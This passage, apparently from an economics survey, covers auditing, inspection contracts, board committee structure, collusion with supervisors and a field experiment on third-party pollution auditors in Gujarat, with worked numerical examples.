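*Dynamic contracting under soft information* (Roger, 2019) extends auditing to an executive who continuously reports cash flows that only she observes. She has no wealth, so the worst penalty is dismissal without the future pay the company has promised her. As in the simple audit model, she is honest if the chance of an audit multiplied by what she would lose exceeds what she would gain by lying. Because she is tempted to overstate cash flows, the chance of an audit should rise with her report, and at an increasing rate, so that larger lies become disproportionately risky.

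A lie adds only to the agent's promised future pay, and she can lose all of it if an audit catches her. This deters lying only while she has enough to lose. After a run of bad results, the promised pay may become too small to keep her honest, and she would then also stop working because she could hide it with false reports. The company therefore has to dismiss her before the promised pay reaches zero, and it gives her what remains as severance. Without the severance, she would have had nothing at stake in her last reports.

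To keep the executive honest, the company must either audit her more often or promise her more. More frequent audits let it keep her on after worse results, so it should audit more when the project is more valuable. It should also make her pay only as sensitive to her reports as is necessary to motivate her, because stronger incentives would increase her temptation to lie, and the company would have to promise her more to keep her honest.

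### When an audit has already done its job

All these contracts depend on the company's commitment to audit. If audits deter every false report, an audit will only confirm what the company already knows, so the company would prefer to avoid the expense. But if the executive expects it to skip the audit, she has no reason to report honestly. Contracts often give the company a right to audit without fixing how often it will audit.

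Suppose, in the audit model, that the company decides whether to audit after it receives the report, and that it keeps whatever the executive forfeits. Neither side can act predictably. If she were certain to be honest, the company would not audit, and she would falsify. If she were certain to falsify, the company would always audit, and she would be honest. In equilibrium, each side randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent. If she falsifies with probability x, an audit is worth its cost when xF = κ, and she is indifferent when pF = bΔ. Hence

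x = κ/F and p = bΔ/F.

With the earlier numbers and b = 0.4, the company audits 20% of the time, as it would under commitment, but the executive now falsifies 40% of the time. A larger bonus makes the company audit more often but doesn't change how often the executive falsifies. Cheaper audits reduce falsification without changing how often the company audits.

In this example, the company's profit is the same as under commitment, because on average it recovers as much from the executive when it catches her as it pays her for false credits. The company loses only if false reports do further harm. If each one leads to a bad decision that costs the company 0.25, and the audit comes too late to prevent it, the average loss is 0.10, out of a profit of 0.16.

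Who receives the penalty also matters. If most of it goes to the state, the company recovers only the false bonus of 0.2. Because an audit costs 0.4, the company never audits, and the executive always falsifies. A penalty large enough to deter her if the company could commit to auditing may therefore have no effect.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, finds the best contract for an agent who privately knows whether his production costs are high or low. A low-cost agent is tempted to claim high costs to get a larger payment. In the usual theory, the principal reduces the output it asks of a high-cost agent, because this makes lying less profitable and so lowers the information rent. When the principal cannot commit to audit, the agent earns no rent whatever his costs, but he sometimes lies. A high-cost agent also has to produce more than he would if the principal knew his costs.

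The extra output makes sense because some of the agents who claim high costs actually have low costs, and it is efficient for them to produce more. But the extra output also makes lying more profitable, which helps explain Khalil's finding that the principal audits more often than it would under commitment. Frequent audits could therefore result from a lack of commitment, even though an observer might take them as a sign that the principal was committed to strict oversight.

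One response is to keep the principal less well informed. In Pollrich (2017), *Mediated audits*, the agent reports to a mediator, who draws a contract from a distribution that depends on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the principal learns before deciding whether to audit. Another response is to delegate the audit decision to someone with a separate reason to audit, as *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) proposes for income tax.

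*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor may be useless when the agent can easily compromise the auditor's independence with bribes. Even very severe penalties for fraud then fail to make auditing worthwhile, which is a second limit on Becker's argument.

### Combining payment with inspection

Computer scientists have recently studied how to choose payment and inspection together when the agent has many possible actions. In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), a principal pays for success but can also inspect the agent's action and withhold payment if it was not the one agreed on. The principal commits to the inspection probabilities in advance.

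Without a restriction on payments, this problem would have a trivial solution. The principal could inspect the agent one time in a million and pay him a million times the cost of his work, but only if an inspection showed he had done it. Inspections would cost almost nothing and the agent would earn no rent, but few people would accept such a job. Ezra and colleagues therefore let an inspection cancel a payment but not trigger one.

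In the example, success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can do thorough work, which costs him 0.35 and always succeeds, or hasty work, which costs him 0.1 and succeeds half the time. He can also do nothing, which succeeds one time in ten. Checking whether he did thorough work costs 0.1.

| Inspection | Payment for success | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
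| One time in three | 0.375 | 0.592 |

Without inspection, the principal has to pay 0.5 to make thorough work as attractive as hasty work. If it always inspects, it can pay the bare cost of thorough work, because the agent earns nothing from any other choice. Random inspection is better still. Ezra and colleagues suggest inspecting with probability 3/7 and paying 0.35, for a profit of 0.607, but on those terms the agent would prefer to do nothing. He would earn 0.02 on average from lucky successes that go uninspected, while thorough work would earn him nothing after its cost. Raising the payment to 0.375 removes this temptation and lets the principal inspect less often. Its profit is then 0.592, the most it can earn in this example from a scheme that the agent willingly follows.

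Ezra and colleagues construct cases in which the best random inspection scheme earns the principal many times what the best fixed one does, with the ratio growing in proportion to the number of actions. They also show that an algorithm can find the best random scheme quickly if inspecting an extra action costs less when the principal is already inspecting others, as when one piece of monitoring software covers several activities. For a somewhat broader class of inspection costs, finding the best random scheme can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

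The analysis is limited to schemes in which the agent does what the principal asks. The principal loses nothing by this restriction when inspections are fixed, but when they are random, it can sometimes earn more from a scheme in which the agent prefers to do something else and risk losing his payment. As in Povel and Strobl's model, insisting on full compliance can cost the principal more than it gains.

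## One board or separate pay and audit committees

In the models so far, a single principal decides both how strongly to tie the agent's pay to performance and how closely to check her. In a large company, the shareholders leave both decisions to a board of directors, which usually has a compensation committee to set the chief executive's pay and an audit committee to oversee the accounts. *Board Committees, CEO Compensation, and Earnings Management* (Laux and Laux, 2007) models the effects of this division.

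Monitoring a firm's accounts takes up directors' time, and strong incentive pay makes more monitoring necessary. Directors who both set pay and monitor the accounts therefore have a personal reason to keep incentives weak. Directors who only set pay have no such reason, because the extra work falls on their colleagues. Separate committees should lead to stronger incentives, and the audit committee should respond by monitoring more closely, so manipulation may rise or fall.

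Laux and Laux (2006), a draft with the same title from three months earlier, reaches a different conclusion about which structure is best for shareholders. The published version, Laux and Laux (2009) in *The Accounting Review*, puts less emphasis on committees. Its abstract now begins with the point that stronger incentives need not increase earnings management, because directors adjust their oversight. The abstract also refers to equity incentives and stock-based pay, whereas the working paper allows for any measure the executive can manipulate.

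### Who decides what, and when

The 2007 model has three stages. First, shareholders hire a chief executive and a board, decide how far the two committees overlap, and set a salary ŵ for the work of the audit committee. The compensation committee then sets the executive's pay, a fixed amount F plus a share b of the performance measure M. Finally, the executive chooses how much real work a₁ and manipulation a₂ to do, while the audit committee chooses how closely to monitor, e, from 0 to 1. Neither sees the other's choice, but each can work out what the other will do.

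The measure is

M = m₁a₁ + m₂(1 − e)a₂.

Each unit of manipulation adds m₂ to the measure if nobody looks beyond the minimum and nothing if monitoring is perfect. The second term, m₂(1 − e)a₂, is the amount by which manipulation inflates the measure. The company's cash flow, before it pays anyone, is

Y = v₁a₁ − v₂(1 − e)a₂.

Here v₂ is the damage that manipulation does to the business, for example through a cancelled research project or a later lawsuit. If the executive alters only the accounts, v₂ can be zero, but shareholders still lose because they pay her for the inflated part of the measure.

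Real work and manipulation cost the executive ½a₁² and ½a₂². Monitoring costs the audit committee c(e), which starts flat and becomes steeper, while setting pay costs the compensation committee nothing. Everyone is risk-neutral, and limited liability applies to the executive's pay. Laux and Laux assume that m₁ is larger than m₂, so a unit of real work always raises the measure more than a unit of manipulation does.

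Shareholders receive

V = Y − F − bM − ŵ.

The audit committee cares about this value with a weight of β, and about its own salary and effort:

βV + ŵ − c(e).

Directors have a higher β if they own more shares, worry more about their reputation, or are more independent of the executive. The compensation committee cares about shareholder value to the same degree, but it bears only part of the burden of monitoring:

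βV + γ(ŵ − c(e)).

The *committee interlock*, γ, is 0 if the two committees work entirely separately and 1 if they have the same members. A board without committees also has γ = 1. γ is between 0 and 1 if some directors sit on both committees, the chair of one is a member of the other, or the full board meets often enough for everyone to share the work.

### Why stronger pay brings closer monitoring

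We can solve the model backwards, starting with the last stage. The executive's best choices follow as in the earlier models:

a₁ = bm₁ and a₂ = bm₂(1 − e).

One more unit of monitoring removes m₂a₂ from the measure, which saves the company bm₂a₂ in pay, and prevents damage of v₂a₂. The audit committee values these savings at β per dollar, so it monitors until

β(v₂ + bm₂)a₂ = c′(e).

A higher b leads the executive to work harder. It also increases monitoring, because each unit of inflation now costs the company more and the executive tries to produce more of it.

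The effect on manipulation is ambiguous because b rewards her for manipulating while the additional monitoring makes manipulation less productive. To see which effect is stronger, suppose that manipulation does no direct damage (v₂ = 0) and monitoring costs ½κe². Combining the two conditions gives

e = βb²m₂²/(βb²m₂² + κ).

As b increases from zero, inflation of the measure rises until e reaches ¼ and then falls. The executive's manipulative effort, a₂, keeps rising until e reaches ½. When e is between ¼ and ½, she therefore puts more effort into manipulation as b increases but inflates the measure less.

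The table shows the pattern for m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0.9, β = 0.5 and κ = 0.1 (a monitoring cost of 0.05e²).

| Sensitivity (b) | Monitoring (e) | Manipulative effort (a₂) | Inflation of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.064 |

A company with weak incentives can therefore have accounts as distorted as those of one with much stronger incentives. Laux and Laux suggest this as one reason research has not found a consistent link between executive pay and accounting fraud.

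### What the compensation committee chooses

The compensation committee sets the fixed pay F at zero, since it has no effect on what the executive does. It chooses b knowing how both she and the audit committee will respond. Its best choice satisfies

v₁m₁ − 2bm₁² − m₂(1 − e)²(v₂ + 2bm₂) + (2 − γ)bm₂(1 − e)(v₂ + bm₂)(de/db) = 0.

The first two terms are the value of the extra real work and what the company pays for it. The third is the damage and extra pay that additional manipulation would cause if monitoring stayed the same. The last is the benefit of the additional monitoring that a higher b causes, and only this term contains γ. As the committees become more separate, the compensation committee subtracts less of the monitoring cost from this benefit, so it chooses a higher b.

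The number 2 appears because monitoring reduces inflation in two ways. It makes each manipulative act less effective and discourages the executive from attempting as many. When the audit committee chooses e, however, it takes her attempts as given, so it counts only the first effect. That is half of what closer monitoring would save, and the committee weights that half by β.

At γ = 1, the last term is smaller but still positive. A board that does both jobs also sets b somewhat higher than it would if its monitoring were fixed. The board cannot commit in advance to monitoring closely, but a higher b exposes the company to larger losses from manipulation, which gives the board a stronger reason to monitor closely later.

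### A worked example

In this example, each unit of real work is worth 1 to the company (v₁ = 1) and the other values are as before. If nobody could manipulate the measure, the company would set b at 0.5 and keep 0.25. If manipulation were possible and nobody monitored it, the best b would be 0.28 and the company would keep 0.138. With an audit committee, the results depend on the interlock.

| Interlock (γ) | Sensitivity (b) | Monitoring (e) | Inflation | Audit salary (ŵ) | Shareholder value (V) | Executive's payoff |
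|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.100 | 0.0127 | 0.1873 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.106 | 0.0111 | 0.1881 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.435 | 0.113 | 0.0095 | 0.1873 | 0.120 |

Separate committees make pay about 15% more sensitive to performance than a single board would, and they monitor more closely. In this case, closer monitoring reduces inflation of the performance measure by more than the stronger incentive raises it, so inflation falls from 0.113 to 0.100. The company still pays the executive about 0.05 for inflation under either structure, because b, the pay per unit of inflation, is higher with separate committees.

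With full separation, b is slightly higher than it would be if manipulation were impossible. At that level of monitoring, raising b further reduces inflation enough to lower the total amount the company pays for it.

A single board and fully separate committees give shareholders the same value, to four decimal places. The single board sets incentives too weak, and the separate compensation committee sets them too strong by almost the same amount.

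### The best overlap for shareholders

Let G be the company's cash flow minus the executive's pay. Shareholders have to pay the audit committee for its expected effort, so ŵ = c(e) and they are left with

G − c(e).

The compensation committee, in contrast, makes its decision after the salary has been fixed. It maximises βG − γc(e), which leads to the same choice as maximising

G − (γ/β)c(e).

The two expressions are identical if γ = β, so this interlock is the best one for shareholders.

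The result combines two errors. The first makes incentives too strong, because the compensation committee ignores the higher salary that shareholders, anticipating a high b, had to offer the audit committee. The second makes them too weak, because members who also sit on the audit committee dislike the work that a high b will cause them. A single board with β = 0.5 counts the full cost of monitoring but only half of any gain in shareholder value, so it treats monitoring as if it cost the company twice as much as it does. At γ = 0.5 the compensation committee counts half of the cost and half of the gain, so the errors cancel.

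In their earlier draft, Laux and Laux found that shareholders should separate the committees completely. That version of the model had no audit salary. They argued that directors would serve without one, because they could always do the minimum without effort and would monitor more only if they cared enough about the company to want to. Without the salary, shareholders receive G, which in the example is 0.2000 with separate committees, 0.1992 at γ = 0.5 and 0.1968 with a single board.

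The question is therefore whether a company has to pay its audit committee more when it plans to give the executive stronger incentives. Laux and Laux support the later version with a 2006 survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, which found that boards often pay committee retainers and that the amount differs between committees. But retainers can differ between committees without varying with the executive's bonus. If the company has to compensate directors for only a fraction φ of their monitoring costs, the best interlock is φβ by the same derivation. The draft corresponds to φ = 0 and the working paper to φ = 1, and real companies are probably somewhere in between.

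Even with full compensation, complete separation may be close to ideal in a large company. Outside directors usually own a small share of the company, so their β may be far below 1, although reputation adds to it. Suppose β is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and monitoring costs directors only 0.005e². The audit committee responds to any b as before, because its interest in the company and its cost of monitoring are both a tenth of what they were. A single board and a fully separate compensation committee also choose the same b as before. But because monitoring now costs so little, shareholders receive 0.1987 with separate committees and 0.1958 with a single board.

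### What the executive prefers

The executive is always best off with fully separate committees. They monitor her more closely, which she dislikes, but they also pay her more for each unit of performance.

To see why the higher pay outweighs the monitoring, we can put her best choices into her payoff, which gives

½b²m₁² + ½b²m₂²(1 − e)².

A higher b always increases the part of the agent's payoff that comes from real work. The part that comes from manipulation can shrink if monitoring increases enough, but Laux and Laux show that this loss never exceeds the gain from real work as long as m₁ is at least as large as m₂. In the example, her payoff is a quarter higher with separate committees than with a single board, even though she inflates the measure less.

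A chief executive who influences how the board is organised might therefore support a strict division between pay and audit. Shareholders with a low β want almost the same thing, so a company's committee structure is weak evidence of whose interests it serves.

Laux and Laux counted the overlap between compensation and audit committees at the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using documents the companies sent to shareholders in 2005. At 12 companies, no member of the compensation committee sat on the audit committee, and at another ten only one did. The chair of the compensation committee sat on the audit committee at seven. Most of these boards thus had fairly little overlap, which could be the choice of shareholders or of executives.

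Overlap can also have practical causes. American stock exchanges required an audit committee to have at least three members, all of them independent of management and able to read financial statements. A company that wants a small board, or cannot find many qualified directors, may have to put the same people on both committees.

### Boards that are friendly to the executive

Directors may also want to please the chief executive, since she can influence their pay and their chances of renomination. Laux and Laux model this by adding δ times her payoff to each committee's payoff. They assume δ is smaller than β, because otherwise the directors would want to give her as much of the company's money as possible.

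A friendly audit committee monitors less. If manipulation does no direct damage, the committee behaves like an independent one whose weight on shareholder value is β − δ. A friendly compensation committee chooses a higher b than shareholders would like. But if its members must also do some of the monitoring, a higher b creates more work for them. The best interlock is therefore higher than β when the board depends on the executive.

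The effect is large in the example. With δ = 0.02, the best interlock rises from 0.5 to about 0.7. With δ = 0.05, a tenth of the weight on shareholder value, a single board is best and yields shareholder value of 0.184, compared with 0.181 for separate committees. Both fall short of the 0.188 that an independent board with the best interlock would achieve, because friendly directors monitor too little.

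In this model, shareholders have more reason to let the pay and audit committees overlap when directors are friendly, though one might expect them to divide power on a board they do not trust. Separating the committees relieves the directors who set pay of the work that generous pay creates, and does not make one committee a check on the other. Having to do that work restrains directors from setting generous pay, and friendly directors need that restraint most. Both the draft and the working paper contain this result, though the draft measures the increase in the best interlock from a starting point of zero.

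### When auditors care little about the company

Separate committees reduced inflation in the example because the audit committee responded strongly to a higher b. If β is only 0.05 and monitoring still costs 0.05e², the audit committee monitors very little under either structure.

| | Separate committees | One board |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (b) | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| Monitoring (e) | 0.034 | 0.033 |
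| Inflation | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Shareholder value | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Separate committees now have slightly more inflation than a single board, which reverses the earlier comparison. With so little monitoring, a higher b mainly rewards manipulation. Laux and Laux prove that separation always increases inflation if β is below a threshold and the cost of monitoring is quadratic. In the example, the threshold is about 0.25, the value of β at which a fully separate compensation committee would bring e to ¼.

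Shareholders receive very slightly more with separate committees here, even though inflation is higher, because the executive's extra work is worth more to them than the extra inflation costs.

At β = 0.27, replacing a single board with separate committees raises b from 0.36 to 0.42 and monitoring from 0.22 to 0.28, but inflation is 0.177 under both structures. A researcher who compared only the quality of the accounts would wrongly conclude that the committees make no difference. Laux and Laux therefore advise researchers who study board structure and earnings management to take the sensitivity of the executive's pay into account.

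### Lump-sum bonuses

Laux and Laux assume linear pay and regard the form of the contract as inessential. The basic idea doesn't depend on it, since directors who have to check the accounts will dislike any contract that invites manipulation. The form matters more for how the audit committee responds. With linear pay, each unit of inflation that the auditors remove saves the company b, the slope of the contract, so the compensation committee can get more monitoring by raising b.

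Suppose instead that the executive earns a lump sum for reaching a target. Removing a unit of inflation from the reported result can then save the whole bonus, but only if the result is just above the target. The directors would want to examine those results closely and would have little reason to examine others. A larger bonus would still make monitoring more valuable in the close cases, but the amount of monitoring would depend mainly on where the company set the target.

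### If the company could commit to monitoring

Much of the model depends on the audit committee's inability to commit to a level of monitoring in advance. If shareholders could write both pay sensitivity (b) and monitoring (e) into the company's rules, they would choose b = 0.483 and e = 0.79 in the main example. The executive would then hardly manipulate, and shareholder value would be 0.210, compared with 0.188 under the best committee structure.

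If the rules set both b and e, committee membership would not matter. Interlock affects the company only because the directors who set pay can influence how much monitoring takes place later.

A company that cannot commit can still gain a lot by making directors care more about its value. With β = 1, the audit committee would count every dollar that its monitoring saves directly, and shareholder value would rise by 0.018 to 0.206. A single board would then be ideal, since γ = β. By comparison, the choice between a single board and the best interlock at β = 0.5 is worth only 0.0008. On these numbers, a company that wants better oversight should address what motivates its directors before deciding how to divide them into committees.

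### Auditors who fear blame

In the model, the audit committee monitors because it cares about shareholder value, but real directors may care more about lawsuits and their own reputation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committee members particular responsibility for financial reporting. Laux and Laux argue that legal penalties would leave their results qualitatively unchanged. A compensation committee whose members do not sit on the audit committee would worry less about those penalties, so it would still choose a higher b.

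However, it is harder for stronger pay to reduce manipulation when the audit committee has a different motive. Suppose the committee bears a penalty of λ for each unit of inflation it misses and doesn't otherwise care what the executive earns. It then monitors until λm₂a₂ equals c′(e). A higher b now increases monitoring only because the executive manipulates more, and no longer because each unit of inflation costs the company more. With the quadratic cost of monitoring, her manipulative effort always rises with b. Inflation still eventually falls as b rises, but only once e has passed ½ instead of ¼.

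Liability can also affect pay directly. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, outside directors agreed to settlements that made them personally liable, and commentators expected such liability to improve oversight. *Effects of Litigation Risk on Board Oversight and CEO Incentive Pay* points out that directors can respond by monitoring more carefully or by reducing performance-based pay, which gives the executive less reason to manipulate the accounts. If the audit committee alone bears the liability and has no influence on the compensation committee, its members can protect themselves only by monitoring.

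### What the compensation committee has to know

The last assumption is that separating the committees loses no information. Both committees know how costly manipulation and monitoring are, and the compensation committee can predict exactly how the audit committee will respond to any b. Laux and Laux acknowledge that they leave out the benefits of communication between directors with different jobs.

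Separation strengthens incentives only if the separate compensation committee knows that a higher b leads the auditors to monitor more. Suppose the committee knows how closely they monitor at present but not that their monitoring responds to b. It would then treat de/db as zero, and the last term of its condition, including γ, would disappear. In the main example it would set b at 0.377, lower than the 0.436 that a well-informed single board would choose. Monitoring would fall to 0.37 and shareholder value to 0.182.

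A single board that made the same mistake would also choose 0.377, so the committee structure would have no effect. But directors who do the monitoring themselves are less likely to make this mistake, because they know from experience how much more carefully they read the accounts when a large bonus depends on the accounts. If separating the committees deprives the compensation committee of that experience, it could weaken incentives, and the company would lose more from the committee's ignorance than it could gain in this example from the best division of the work.

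## Other reasons to divide or join oversight

In Laux and Laux's model, directors already have the information they need about the company, and nobody tries to bribe them. Real executives can withhold information from directors who might dismiss them, or reward an overseer for keeping quiet. Companies can also hire an outside auditor to do checks they would be tempted to skip themselves. Each of these affects whether one body or several should oversee an executive, for reasons unrelated to who bears the burden of monitoring.

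### What an executive tells her board

Most boards spend more time advising the chief executive than deciding whether to dismiss her. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2003) study how these two jobs interfere with each other. If the executive tells the board more about the business, she gets better advice, but the board can also judge her ability more accurately.

In their model, the company considers a risky project, such as entering a new market. The executive has information about whether the company is ready for it, and the board knows more about the industry. An able executive's information is always right, while a less able one's is right with probability p. Nobody, including the executive, knows which kind she is.

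She decides whether to share her information, and the board then recommends for or against the project. Afterwards, the board monitors her with probability π. Monitoring always uncovers the true state of the company, and with probability t it also reveals her ability directly. If she shared her information, the board can compare it with the truth, and a mismatch proves that she is less able. The board replaces her if it learns in either way that she is less able. Otherwise she keeps her job, so extra information about her ability can only put it at risk.

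Let w be the share of the company she owns, b the value she places on keeping her job, and R the amount that better advice adds to the company. Replacing a less able executive with an average one adds D. If a fraction q of executives are able, then whenever the board monitors her, having shared her information raises her risk of dismissal by

κ = (1 − t)(1 − q)(1 − p).

The 2003 draft gives a larger κ because it also counts able executives, but their information always matches the truth. She shares what she knows if wR + πκwD ≥ πκb, which means that the board can monitor her with a probability of at most

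π₀ = wR / (κ(b − wD)).

Suppose half of all executives are able, the others are right 60% of the time, and monitoring reveals ability directly half the time. If the board monitors an executive, sharing information then raises her risk of dismissal from 25% to 35%. Suppose also that her job is worth $2 million to her, R and D are each $10 million, and monitoring is free. The table shows how much advice and monitoring together add to the company's value, in millions of dollars.

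| Executive's stake (w) | Most monitoring she accepts (π₀) | One board | Two boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.26 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| 1.5% | 0.81 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| 2% | No limit | 13.5 | 12.5 |

With a stake of 1%, a single board does best to monitor her only about half the time. If it always monitored her, she would tell it nothing, and the company would gain only $2.5 million. Adams and Ferreira call a board that deliberately limits its monitoring "management friendly".

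The last column represents a system like Germany's, in which a management board advises the executive and a separate supervisory board can dismiss her. She can speak freely to her advisers as long as they do not pass on what she says. The company always gets good advice worth $10 million, but the supervisory board cannot compare her information with the truth, so its monitoring adds $2.5 million instead of $3.5 million. In this example, two boards are better if her stake is below about 1.3%.

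Rules that require more independent directors can therefore backfire in a company with a single board, but not in one with a separate supervisory board. Letting companies choose their own structure also has a drawback, because an executive may press for two boards just to make her dismissal less likely.

In the model, monitoring first falls and then rises as the executive's stake grows. Adams and Ferreira found roughly this pattern at 358 large American companies in 1998, whether they measured monitoring by the share of outside directors or by the share of meeting time that directors spent on monitoring committees. But companies choose stakes and boards together, so the pattern supports the theory only loosely.

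Critics of German boards complain that supervisors hear too little from managers. In the model, managers are open with their advisers because supervisors hear so little. If the two boards told each other everything, managers would be as guarded as they are with a single board.

The argument is about separating advice from the power to dismiss, rather than separating the compensation and audit committees. It could extend to those committees if an executive who tells one of them which figures she can influence also shows the other where to look for manipulation. But the compensation committee would then have to set her bonus without knowing what the auditors had found.

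### Paying a supervisor to refuse bribes

An overseer who finds damaging evidence can take a bribe to hide it. The standard model of this problem is in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published as a journal article in 1986. In the model, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that she can hide but cannot forge.

Suppose a job is equally likely to cost a contractor 4 or 10, and only he knows which. A client who wants the job done in either case has to pay 10, so the contractor keeps an information rent of 6 when the cost is 4. The client hires a supervisor. When the cost is 4, the supervisor finds proof of it half the time, and the client then pays only 4.

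The contractor would pay up to 6 to suppress the proof, so the client has to reward the supervisor for revealing it by at least as much as the bribe would be worth to him. A bribe is usually worth less to the supervisor than it costs the contractor, because it may take the form of favours and both sides risk exposure. If each dollar that reaches the supervisor costs the contractor τ dollars, the reward has to be 6/τ. At τ = 1.5, the client pays a reward of 4 and keeps 2 of the 6 she saves. At τ = 1, the reward uses up the entire saving, so the client gains nothing from having a supervisor.

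The client might recover the reward by paying the supervisor a lower salary. The supervisor finds proof on a quarter of all jobs, so a reward of 6 is worth 1.5 to her on average. If she were risk-neutral and nothing prevented a salary cut of 1.5, the threat of bribery would cost the client nothing. An extremely risk-averse supervisor would give up almost no salary for an uncertain reward. Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, examine the cases in between.

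The contractor can also pay the supervisor to stop looking before she has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. In the example, the contractor would pay up to 3 to prevent a search that has an even chance of costing him 6. At τ = 1, that equals the reward the supervisor would expect to lose, so her only gain from accepting would be the effort she saves.

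Rewarding the supervisor for her reports is riskier if she can forge evidence. She can then threaten an honest agent with a false report, and the reward makes her threat believable.

### More than one auditor

In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a company that can use two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is honest but more expensive. The company can use the external auditor occasionally to check on the internal one.

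In the contractor example with τ = 1, suppose the client sends an external auditor a quarter of the time when the supervisor reports nothing. The auditor finds any proof the supervisor has hidden, and the supervisor then pays a penalty of 6. The supervisor's silence is now worth only 4.5 to the contractor, and the supervisor expects to lose 1.5 by selling it, so a reward of 3, half the earlier amount, is enough to keep her honest. The auditor is worth using if each visit costs less than 4. As with other audits that work by deterrence, the client has to commit to the visits in advance.

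Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1999 that dividing information between regulators can also make bribery less of a problem, because a regulator who has only part of the information can offer less in return for a bribe.

Suppose a regulated company is charging too much, and evidence about its fuel costs and its labour costs would each help show this. The company keeps an excess profit of 8 if neither piece of evidence is reported, 2 if one is and nothing if both are. If a single regulator finds both pieces, the company would pay her up to 8 to hide them, so the government has to offer her 8 to report them. Now suppose one regulator studies fuel and another studies labour, and both find evidence. If one reports, the company would pay the other at most 2 to stay silent. The government can therefore pay them 2 each when both report, for a total of 4.

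If only one regulator reports, the government has to pay her 6, because her silence would raise the company's profit from 2 to 8. This larger reward also stops the company from bribing both regulators at once. Each could earn 6 by reporting alone, so silencing both would cost the company 12, but it would gain only 8.

The saving arises because one piece of evidence makes the other less valuable to hide. If each piece reduced the profit by 4 regardless of the other, two regulators would need the same total reward as one. The saving also depends on the regulators not colluding with each other. If both have found evidence, they could agree to hide one piece and split the reward of 6 for a lone report instead of the 4 they would get if both reported.

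### How independent should a board be?

*Executive Compensation, Monitoring and Collusion in Boards of Directors* (Bourjade and Germain, 2015) applies Tirole's idea to directors who might cover up for a chief executive. The executive privately knows her own ability and which of two projects suits the state of the economy, and she gets a private benefit from one of the projects. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. They also set her pay, or leave it to a compensation committee that shares their aims.

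A more independent board is harder to bribe but knows less. The paper represents both effects with one number, τ, which is again the amount the executive must spend to give directors a dollar's worth of bribe. The board discovers the truth with probability 1/τ. Suppose the executive faces a fine of 6 for misreporting which project is better, so she would pay up to 6 to have the directors hide it. At τ = 1 the directors always find out, and the bribe can be worth up to 6 to them. At τ = 2 they find out only half the time, and the bribe can be worth at most 3 to them.

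If the board is independent enough, bribing it is no longer worthwhile, and shareholders can treat it as honest. They should choose such a board if picking the right project matters a great deal or if a moderate level of independence is enough to prevent bribery. Otherwise, the executive's pay contract may be enough to make her report truthfully, however closely the board monitors her, and shareholders may then prefer a less independent board. Adams and Ferreira also conclude that a board can be too independent, but in their model this is because the executive stops talking to it.

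Both papers assume that the benefits and drawbacks of independence come together. A board that could learn the facts without depending on the executive would avoid much of this trade-off, which is one argument for giving auditors their own access to a company's records.

### An auditor with its own reason to audit

A separate auditor can help a company that cannot commit to auditing. In the earlier example of this problem, an audit cost 0.4 and the penalty was 1. The executive falsified 40% of the time, and the resulting bad decisions cost the company 0.10 on average.

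Suppose instead that an outside auditor pays for her own audits and earns a bounty of 4 for each false report she exposes. An audit is worthwhile for her if at least 10% of reports are false. In equilibrium, the executive falsifies 10% of the time instead of 40%, and the average loss from bad decisions falls to 0.025. The auditor checks 20% of reports, as the company did, and the bounties just cover her costs. The company couldn't get this result by doing the audits itself, because it gains nothing by paying itself a bounty.

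Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee made this argument about income tax in *Delegation as Commitment*. A government that cannot credibly promise to audit can leave the decision to an agency whose incentives lead it to audit as often as the government would have liked to promise. Roland Strausz argued in 1997 that an employer can also gain by having a supervisor monitor a worker, because the employer can then set the supervisor's incentives separately.

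The company has to stick to the auditor's contract. An audit costs 0.4 and, at a falsification rate of 10%, recovers an average of 0.1 in penalties. The company and the auditor could save 0.3 per audit by secretly agreeing to skip it. If the executive suspected this, she would go back to falsifying.

A large bounty also makes a different kind of fraud profitable. The executive could deliberately file a false report, let the auditor expose it, and share with the auditor the 3 left from the bounty after paying the penalty. A bounty no larger than the penalty would prevent this, but the auditor would then be no more eager to audit than the company was. The company could instead pay the auditor a fee for each audit, regardless of the result, but somebody would have to check that the auditor had done the work.

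### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these remedies together. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons and reported them to the state regulator. Control plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

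Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, from a central pool.
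- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

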